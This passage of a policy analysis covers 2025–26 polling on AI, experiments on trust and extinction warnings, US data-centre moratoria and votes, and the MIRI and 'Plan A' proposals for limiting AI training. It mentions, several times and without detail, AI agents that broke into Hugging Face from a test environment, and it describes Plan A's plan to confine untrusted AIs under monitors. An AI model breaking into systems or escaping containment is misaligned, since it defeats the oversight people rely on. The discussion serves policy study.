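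The polls can't separate two possible causes of the jump. In 2023, prominent researchers and company heads publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction, and this may have spilled over into concern about AI in daily life, which is what Pew asks about. But ChatGPT had appeared at the end of 2022, so millions of people were also using a capable chatbot for the first time, and many were wondering about their jobs.

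The trend is less steady when people are asked whether AI does more harm than good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought so fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. These figures suggest that general opinion of AI can recover within two years, far faster than opinion of nuclear power did, but that the recovery is fragile.

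The break-ins of summer 2026 changed poll results surprisingly little. Reuters found that roughly the same share of voters feared for humankind's future in October 2026 as in August 2025. The polls on pace were at 63% and 65% before the break-ins and 64% afterwards. If every frontier accident quickly spread fear to all AI, these figures should have risen. Perhaps most people who were likely to worry already did, or were not following the news about Hugging Face.

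The totals may also hide a partisan split. In YouGov's early June poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, the AP-NORC figures were 76% and 54% (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The pollsters used different answer options, so some of the change may not be real. But Trump called warnings about AI a hoax between the two polls, which may have changed the minds of Republicans who follow his lead. If so, AI is becoming a partisan subject, as gain-of-function research did.

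So far, Republicans and Democrats are only partly split on AI regulation. In the October Reuters poll, 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats supported making it stricter. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Pointer reports that 23% of adults trust Democrats more on the issue, 21% trust Republicans more and 39% trust neither.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Across all 25 countries, the median share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%. The share was about half in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea.

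China was not among those countries, and evidence on Chinese opinion is limited. In a 2023 KPMG study cited by Axios, 86% of Chinese respondents had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% of Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Chinese respondents to such online surveys are more urban and educated than the population as a whole, and they may hesitate to criticise the government to a pollster.

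Neither question was about a pause or superintelligence. The Chinese public's high confidence in regulators might make it readily accept a limit if the government announced one. But a public that sees mostly benefits in AI would put little pressure on the government to agree to one.

### Experiments on trust and warnings

A poll can show that people who hold one attitude also tend to hold another, but not whether one caused the other. To test that, researchers need to give randomly assigned groups different information and compare their answers.

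*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, people read that either an algorithm or an official at a government agency had made a mistake, such as miscalculating somebody's disability benefit. They then judged how likely another algorithm, or another official, was to make a mistake elsewhere. People generalised more from the algorithm's failure than from the official's. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems resemble one another more than humans do.

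This is the most direct experimental evidence that one AI system's failure can damage trust in another. But the second algorithm did much the same job as the first, so the result doesn't show how far distrust would spread to very different uses, such as from frontier training to software that reads X-rays. The comparison with human officials doesn't show this either. People may also have been partly right to generalise, because two agencies might buy the same software, and thousands of AI products now run on models from a few companies.

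If perceived similarity is what matters, regulators could help keep a limit narrow by giving the restricted systems their own name and showing how they differ from permitted ones. Biologists who support a ban on mirror bacteria already carefully distinguish them from mirror molecules. Drawing this kind of distinction is harder for AI companies because they sell their most capable models under the same brand names as their ordinary ones.

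Another worry is that warnings about extinction might distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

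The critics' worry about distraction therefore looks mistaken, at least when people read a few headlines once. With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a large effect. But years of constant coverage could still crowd out other subjects in newspapers and parliaments, and a survey experiment can't measure that.

This result is only partly reassuring for supporters of a narrow limit. If concern about extinction adds to existing concerns without replacing them, warnings about frontier training will reach people who already worry about AI for other reasons, and who may want a broader law than the people issuing the warnings do. The experiments also don't show whether the headlines made anybody less willing to use or permit ordinary AI.

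Campaigners have also begun to test what moves people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction had the least in every demographic group. In their separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

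The researchers offer three explanations for the weak response to extinction: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Ranking messages can't show which of these is responsible, or whether people just found the claim hard to believe. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want more public pressure on AI policy, and they recommend using everyday concerns to build demand for measures against AI's risks in general.

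This is probably sound campaign advice, and it doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline can make people more concerned without making them act. But the extra support gained this way would make a limit harder to keep narrow. Somebody who joins a campaign because a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide wants safer chatbots, and a ban on training superintelligence would leave that chatbot running.

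Few studies have tested whether people still support a pause when told about its drawbacks. A pause might delay a medicine, reduce the value of a pension fund or let a rival country catch up. CNBC's question mentioned the risk of a rival catching up, and a third of voters chose to continue. Researchers could tell randomly chosen respondents that a pause would delay a treatment for a disease in their family by five years, then see how many still supported it. They could also vary the length of the pause, since a voter who accepts six months may not accept twenty years.

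Few studies have tested whether warnings about frontier AI training change people's views of ordinary AI. Researchers could give one group a warning about frontier training, a second group an unrelated article, and a third group the warning plus an explanation that the proposed limit would not apply to medical software. They could then ask everyone whether they would let a hospital use AI to read their X-rays. If people judge AI by their general feeling about it, as the affect heuristic suggests, the explanation may not be enough to undo the effect of the warning.

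## Moratoria on AI data centers

Many Americans voted on data centres in 2026, though they have had no chance to vote on training runs. Data centres are the buildings full of computers where companies train AI models and run them for customers. A moratorium on new ones is a broad restriction, because it can't slow dangerous training without also slowing almost everything else that needs a lot of computers. It is also popular, and has brought together people worried about human extinction and people worried about higher electricity bills.

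### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known left-wing members of Congress, announced a bill for a national moratorium. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed certain other laws. Work on partly built sites would have to stop. Existing data centres could keep running, but the bill doesn't specify whether replacing old chips with faster ones would count as upgrading.

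A site would count as an AI data centre if anyone used it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts (MW) and had either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. This second test identifies AI by its typical hardware, so it would leave out many warehouses of ordinary servers but include a big enough supercomputer, even one used only to model the climate. Neither test separates training AI models from running them, so a company that needed a new building to run a translation app would face the same halt as one that wanted to train a superintelligence.

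The bill's opening findings are mostly about AI itself. They quote AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping people out, several executives' predictions of mass unemployment, and earlier calls for a pause. One finding concerns a data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans, but none mentions water. In a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez also complained of sexual deepfakes, surveillance by immigration officers and inflated electricity bills.

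To end the halt, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, to ensure they were safe and did not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity". It would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Data centres built afterwards could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. Even then, the halt would continue until one of the new laws expressly ended it.

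These conditions for relaxing the moratorium are far more demanding than those of the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA. It would be hard to prove that a data center had not raised anyone's utility bill, and politicians disagree about what to do when machines replace workers. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

The conditions also would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model for its own use, even if Congress met all of them. Federal approval would apply to products before release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a company's test environment.

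To stop companies from building abroad instead, the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The United States wouldn't have such laws when the ban began, and probably no other country would either, so the ban would initially cover almost the whole world. China could still build data centres with its own chips.

### Ordinary work and dangerous training

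Almost every internet service, including social media and streaming television, depends on data centres (Capital B, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). New York's moratorium covers large buildings that provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery to other companies (Rockland County Business Journal, *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One Year Moratorium*, 2026). A hospital that rents cloud software to read X-rays may therefore depend on the same kind of building as a company that trains frontier models.

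If nobody can add computing capacity, AI companies have to divide what they already have between training models and serving customers. They could train less to serve more customers, or they could raise prices to reduce demand and use the freed computers for training. A moratorium leaves this choice to them. If they are racing to build the most capable model, some would probably keep training and charge customers more.

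Existing buildings already hold enough chips for very large runs. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and each does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's leading chip of 2023 manages in training. The time needed to reach California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 29 days. Elon Musk's company xAI had installed about that many chips at its Memphis site by late 2024, and the largest sites now hold many more.

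A freeze would matter more as time passed if each generation of models needed several times as much computation as the last. But developers would look for ways to train with less. Some people who want a treaty against superintelligence expect a one-year freeze to delay the most capable models by only a few months. They also worry that after the freeze, companies could install a backlog of better chips at once, and capabilities might jump before anybody had learned to control them.

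### New York, Texas and other states

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres on 14 July 2026. Maine's legislature had passed one in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026).

Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order suspends certain state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more until officials finish a review of energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the order doesn't cover local permits or applications that the state had already judged complete. The order also exempts buildings used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical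 care, so a hospital's own data centre is exempt, but a cloud company that sells computing to hospitals is not.

The legislature had passed a broader bill in June. It defines a data centre as any facility with a peak demand of at least 1 MW, though some duties start at 5 or 20 MW. It exempts projects already under construction. Hochul had not signed or vetoed the bill by 23 November and had until the end of the year to decide, as WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reported.

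In May, Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium". By October, her pause was central to her campaign, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred her order to the legislature's bill. The order affects those companies fairly little, since New York had not attracted the largest data centres.

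Texas has attracted data centers, so a halt there would matter much more. By the summer, developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of projects to the state's grid, about five times its peak demand, though many of those projects may never be built. On 3 August the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped new connections and ordered an audit of the industry. He later suspended air permits. He did not declare a formal moratorium, and several of his measures were due to expire around the end of the year, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*.

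In November Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to ban all new data center approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans. She takes office on 19 January 2027. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) lists the laws she wants, which concern electricity, water, tax breaks and residents' say in decisions. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she has since said she doesn't think she can stop projects the state has already approved.

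The ban would still let many projects go ahead. Zeitlin, in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, cites an estimate that Texas has 25 GW of data centres under construction and another 4.6 GW with permits. A further 90 GW of projects at an earlier stage would have to wait. The legislature sits until May 2027, so the ban could last several months, or longer if lawmakers fail to agree.

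In both states, officials can end the halt even if nobody has made AI safer. The Sanders bill opens with the fear of extinction, but neither state's conditions for lifting the halt address that risk. Once officials settle who pays for power lines, a company can build a data centre and train whatever it likes there, unless another law prevents it.

California decided to regulate data centres without stopping construction. Seven laws signed in September require more reporting and environmental review, and direct regulators to keep the costs of serving data centres off other customers' bills, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026). Negotiators in Illinois failed to agree on a similar bill in early December, and its sponsor said they still had to resolve "everything" (CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026)).

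### The votes of November 2026

More than 100 American communities had adopted their own moratoria by March, according to Sanders's office. On 3 November voters in ten states considered 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, by the count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings on large industrial projects. Other trackers included a few more measures but reported similar results.

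The measures were all local, and many were modest. A typical one capped new data centres at 25 MW, and some paused approvals for only 180 days. Granville, Hubbard and Urbana in Ohio banned data centres outright by margins of more than three to one. Voters in Kansas approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

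A few people can start a campaign to restrict data centers. Residents of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, needed 212 valid signatures to put a 25 MW limit on the ballot and gathered 229, an organiser said in Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. More than 76% of voters then approved it. Across the country, about 266,000 people voted on local measures and 77% supported restrictions, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*. These voters were a tiny, self-selected part of the electorate, since most of the votes took place where residents had already organised.

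Projects that already had approval often kept it, because state law protects developers' existing rights. National Law Review adds that owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they face less competition. A moratorium could therefore benefit some of the industry's largest companies, which it was meant to restrain.

The elections also increased support for moratoria in higher offices. Slade and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, counted six winning candidates for governor who backed a moratorium and at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who wanted a national one. Those 47 are about a tenth of Congress, and President Trump strongly supports building data centres, so the Sanders bill is still very unlikely to become law soon.

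### What people say about construction near them

Other pollsters have confirmed Gallup's finding that about seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their area. The figure was 70% of voters in a Fox News poll and 76% in an NBC exit poll in November. Majorities were smaller in polls that asked about comfort or covered a single state. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that six in ten adults told Pew they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre nearby, and an October poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55% of Ohioans opposed construction in their community.

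How strongly people feel is less clear. In the exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But in an October poll of likely voters in New York, only 2% named data centres the most important issue in the governor's race. Both findings can be true, because a voter can have several major concerns and still care most about the cost of living.

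In an August poll by Siena University, New Yorkers supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one. A month later, 63% said they wouldn't want a data centre near them even after the moratorium expired, so better rules may not win people over. None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept a data centre that ran ordinary software but trained no frontier models.

### The dispute over alliances

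People who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to join the campaigns against data centres. The first argument for joining is that these campaigns can draw large crowds. In March, about 200 people marched in San Francisco in what Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. Six months earlier, hundreds had come to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. More than a hundred spoke against a data centre reportedly meant for Meta, and the meeting lasted until after 2 a.m. The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew.

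Nationally, over 25 projects worth more than $50 billion were cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, according to the climate news site Heatmap. Marches about extinction have not cost the industry nearly as much. Supporters of an alliance also see a moratorium as a first step, because it would give companies that want to build again a reason to accept safety laws. But a local victory may only move the project elsewhere. After a developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar data centre a hundred miles to the north.

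Some safety advocates also dislike the arguments they would be endorsing by backing a moratorium. Press reports cite water more often than any other reason for local opposition, but Understanding AI points out that data centres use little water compared with farms or factories. National totals don't show whether a particular village's wells can meet the demand. Still, campaigners who repeat a weak claim about water may lose credibility on superintelligence, where the evidence is harder to check. The complaint about electricity is stronger, because data centres use a lot of it and utilities sometimes charge all their customers for the new infrastructure.

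Some also fear that a bill from Sanders will make AI safety look like a left-wing cause hostile to technology, and so damage later proposals to limit training. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a moratorium but partly agrees. It argues that rural conservatives joined the campaigns to keep control of their land and water, and may leave if the cause comes to mean redistribution and climate justice.

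So far, opinion has not split neatly along party lines. Abbott's pause was a Republican measure, and the Republican candidates for Michigan senator and Pennsylvania governor both supported pausing construction. But when Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's separate call to stop building AI that humans can't control, none embraced it (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). Only two supported pausing data centres, to varying degrees, so politicians who support a pause on construction are evidently not always ready to stop AI training.

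The policy commentator Leicht made the most thorough argument against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, months before the Sanders bill. He thinks too few people will march about loss of control over AI, so organisers would have to recruit people angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies. Members of a movement commit to specific demands and tend to see any change as betrayal, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Leicht says a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a threshold near $10^{25}$ FLOP, would already have an unworkable demand.

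Road safety campaigners can justify changing their demands by pointing to the number of deaths. Nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling, so leaders of an AI movement would struggle to justify changing theirs. Leicht expects simpler causes to take over, and politicians to satisfy a vague demand for "regulation" with laws that do little about catastrophe.

Leicht also thinks a movement could ruin what safety advocates already have. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a measure that would have blocked state AI laws, and he credits this partly to opposition that looked genuine. If wealthy donors had organised that opposition, the measure's supporters could have dismissed it. If there were a movement, careful experts would also be blamed for what radicals said. Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow aims, such as protecting children or artists, which could support particular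 laws without tying every safety organisation to one movement.

In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and the laws will reflect whichever organised groups get involved. The industry will always have more money than safety advocates, so the advocates need allies with votes. In the same article, John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". Because so few people mobilise over extinction risk, an alliance may be the only way to get it onto the agenda.

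The events of 2026 partly support both sides. McCoy was right about where the power was, as no safety organisation could have persuaded the governors of New York and Texas to stop anything. The campaigns also looked genuine, and one campaign group claims that companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1. But Leicht was right that popular anger need not produce safety policy. The measures that took effect restricted electricity use and buildings, and did not address the dangers safety advocates care about most. This is only weak evidence that safety advocates would lose control of a movement, since they had not organised most of these campaigns.

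His worry about radicals also has some basis. On 10 April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

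### Who decides and who pays

Many opponents of data centres would reject being seen as useful allies who have misunderstood the real problem. The journalist Jasmine Sun's *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) describes "AI populism" as the view that AI is an elite project that people should resist. On this view, ChatGPT's usefulness hardly matters, because billionaires are imposing a change that nobody else agreed to, and layoffs and surveillance are part of its purpose.

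Sun sees data centre moratoria as a way for people to use what little leverage they have over AI. Most people know nobody at an AI company and have no influence over what it builds, but a planning meeting is one of the few places where officials have to listen to them. Sun's friends in the industry call moratoria foolish because companies will build elsewhere. She thinks they are probably right that companies will, but that they overlook why people want moratoria. She expects the conflict to end peacefully only through a bargain that addresses people's main fears and shares out the gains, though she says she doesn't know what it would contain.

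The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls the dispute "a fight about power, not progress". It argues that the harms of data centres are well documented, while promises of economic benefits are speculative and often don't distinguish temporary construction work from permanent jobs. Towns may also give up large amounts of tax revenue to attract a project. Capital B describes the campaigns as part of a longer struggle over industrial pollution in Black neighbourhoods. It gives the example of Memphis, where residents challenged the pollution from xAI's data centre and the lack of public oversight, and asked for a say in whether companies could build there at all.

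The New Republic makes a similar argument about rural towns, and compares data centres with the trade agreements of the 1990s. Politicians promised that those agreements would benefit the country, but hardly consulted the towns that were about to lose their factories.

These objections to data centers don't depend on a mistaken belief about AI. Somebody can think that chatbots are useful and that superintelligence is decades away, and still object to paying for a trillion-dollar company's power lines. Neither a narrow limit on training nor proof that the models were safe would resolve that objection. Much of the opposition began with the buildings and the companies rather than with a fear of frontier training, though supporters of a narrow limit may see it as spillover from that fear.

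Local consent is a poor way to control catastrophic risk. Residents near a data centre bear its noise and may share its costs, so they have a strong claim to decide whether it is worth having. But if a model trained there could endanger people everywhere, one town's agreement would not be enough. Local voters may also reject even modest measures, as Harwood's did when they declined to require hearings.

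## Proposed limits on AI training and what they would leave in use

A town that refuses a data centre can't stop a company from training the same model somewhere else. Two groups of researchers have drafted plans for governments to restrict training worldwide while the public goes on using AI. The first group, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let people keep roughly the models that exist when the agreement starts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, instead recommends a "Plan A" in which models keep improving under supervision for years, until they are about as capable as the best human experts.

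### The MIRI agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement. They would start as the only members of its Executive Council, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system from day to day. The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
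| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which European law presumes systemic risk, and at a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, so the agreement would have forbidden it. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the approximation $C \approx 6ND$. That is just under the limit, so it would be allowed if inspectors approved it.

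Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, either. They therefore chose a size they thought safe with the methods of 2025 and left some margin for better methods. They call the numbers guesses that negotiators should revise.

To get approval, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and agree in writing before the training run could start. They could later order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. However, the technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and some of these could exceed the ban's threshold.

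Inspectors can only enforce a limit on computation if they know where the computers are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored facility. (The H100 is the Nvidia chip that most large developers used in 2023, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners would need approval to move chips, and broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified that they were destroyed. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

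The agreement would also ban research on better methods for building general AI and research that would make cheating harder to detect. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and rewards for whistleblowers. The authors hope to keep the ban narrow but concede it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

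Ordinary users would notice little effect from these limits at first. Companies could keep running existing models in monitored buildings and adapt them with modest further training. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. Many of these are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, so they would prevent only large modifications. The proposal's rules on hardware and research are broader than its limits on users.

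### Why the limit has to come first

Scher and colleagues argue for acting early mainly because a limit on training works only while finished models are safe to run. Training happens in a few large buildings, but people can copy a finished model and run it on far fewer chips. Once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe when it is run, governments also have to control inference, which would be much more invasive.

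To enforce the agreement as drafted, inspectors mainly have to tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one, which in principle they can do without reading anybody's conversations. But if an old model could help a user design a biological weapon, somebody would have to check what each user was doing with it. The same problem arises if a model can do most of the work of AI research, because its owner could use it to discover training methods that fit under the threshold.

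This argument is persuasive, but it has become harder to defend since 2025. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running when they did it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since restricted some uses of their own models. These restrictions were company precautions and don't prove that any model on sale could cause a catastrophe. But governments that adopted the agreement now would have to decide whether every existing model was safe enough to leave alone. With each year of delay, the public would get to keep better AI, which would be harder to leave unpoliced.

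### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2040* as a year-by-year story of what it recommends, not what it predicts. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo puts the chance of Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, according to the summary of a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Cox.

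The two governments start much as they would under the MIRI agreement, by locating chips and moving them to data centres that each side can inspect. The plans then diverge. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains that companies train better models from the early 2030s under a shared ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. The companies can sell these models, and people everywhere can use them.

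In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the limit on AI capability, at about the level of the best human experts. They set huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment and most other problems, including disease. Because the project doesn't assume the AIs are trustworthy, it relies mainly on keeping them in secure data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while other AIs and human monitors watch them.

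Other countries accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. In the United States, a "citizen's dividend" replaces lost wages. It pays each person $25,000 a year when it begins in 2033 and $1.6 million a year by 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

Those sums are assumptions of the scenario, not a forecast of what a limit on AI would pay. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years because it is tied to computing power, which is assumed to grow enormously. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project announcement quotes a footnote in which world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year on average. China's economy, one of the fastest-growing in history, grew by about 10% a year for three decades. Historical growth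 rates can't rule out these extraordinary figures, because AI that could replace nearly all human labour would have no precedent. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a sympathetic survey of the debate, calls the economic projections too optimistic and argues that the plan could survive much slower growth.

The ceiling is also much vaguer than a FLOP limit. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries ban it. A critical forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that an agreement should provide a procedure for settling such disputes, especially when each side could destroy the other's data centres. A co-author of the scenario replied that the team had debated how much structure to add,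 would welcome a better proposal, and thought even this arrangement was much better than none. That may be true, but it lets whichever government can apply more pressure decide where the limit falls.

Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but predicted that it wouldn't work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and proceed. Scher and colleagues also warn that the first AIs able to help with alignment might not be able to solve it quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Scher and colleagues would therefore stop well below the capability level at which Plan A pauses.

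### Two ways to keep the public's support

The AI Futures Project assumes people will support a limit for longer if they keep benefiting from the AI it permits. MIRI's researchers assume people will be content with the AI they already have, provided they understand the danger.

Britain's embryo law is a somewhat encouraging precedent for the AI Futures Project, since fertility treatment grew while the 14-day limit stayed in place. Companies that sell gene therapies have even come to defend the limit on heritable editing. But those companies don't want to edit embryos, whereas an AI company's next product is usually a more capable version of its last one. Every successful year under the AI limit would give the company more money and a stronger case for raising it.

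Plan A would also have to win over people who are losing their jobs. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Most American voters already see AI as a threat to workers, so the plan would bring about something they fear and then compensate them for it. If the dividend arrived late, or voters doubted that it would last, they would probably be angry at all AI.

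The MIRI agreement requires less of people at the start. Nobody would have to give up a chatbot, and companies would keep finding new uses for existing models. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks even AI frozen at today's level would transform society, which makes the freeze sound less bleak. Over time, though, people would hear about treatments that better models might have found, and some would probably turn against the freeze.

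### How a compute threshold wears away

A compute threshold weakens even if everybody obeys it, because developers learn to get the same result from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If a result takes $C_0$ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it takes

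$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}.$$

The table shows how much compute it would take later to train a model as capable as one that needs $10^{25}$ FLOP to train today, at the threefold rate and at a sixfold rate. The sixfold rate is only an illustration, but progress might well speed up if AI did more of the research.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ |
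| 1 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 3 | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 4 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 5 | $4.1 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ |

At the threefold rate, the compute needed to train this model falls below the threshold of MIRI's ban after a little more than two years. At the sixfold rate, it does so after about 15 months, and within four years a developer could train the model without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that could stay unmonitored, need about a week for $10^{22}$ FLOP. At that speed, training the model would take 20 years today. In five years, it would take a month at the threefold rate, or 23 hours at the sixfold rate.

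Governments could leave the threshold where it is and accept that it will permit more capable models each year. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a legal run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would achieve what takes $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP today, more than double California's threshold. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, the same run would achieve what takes $7.8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP today.

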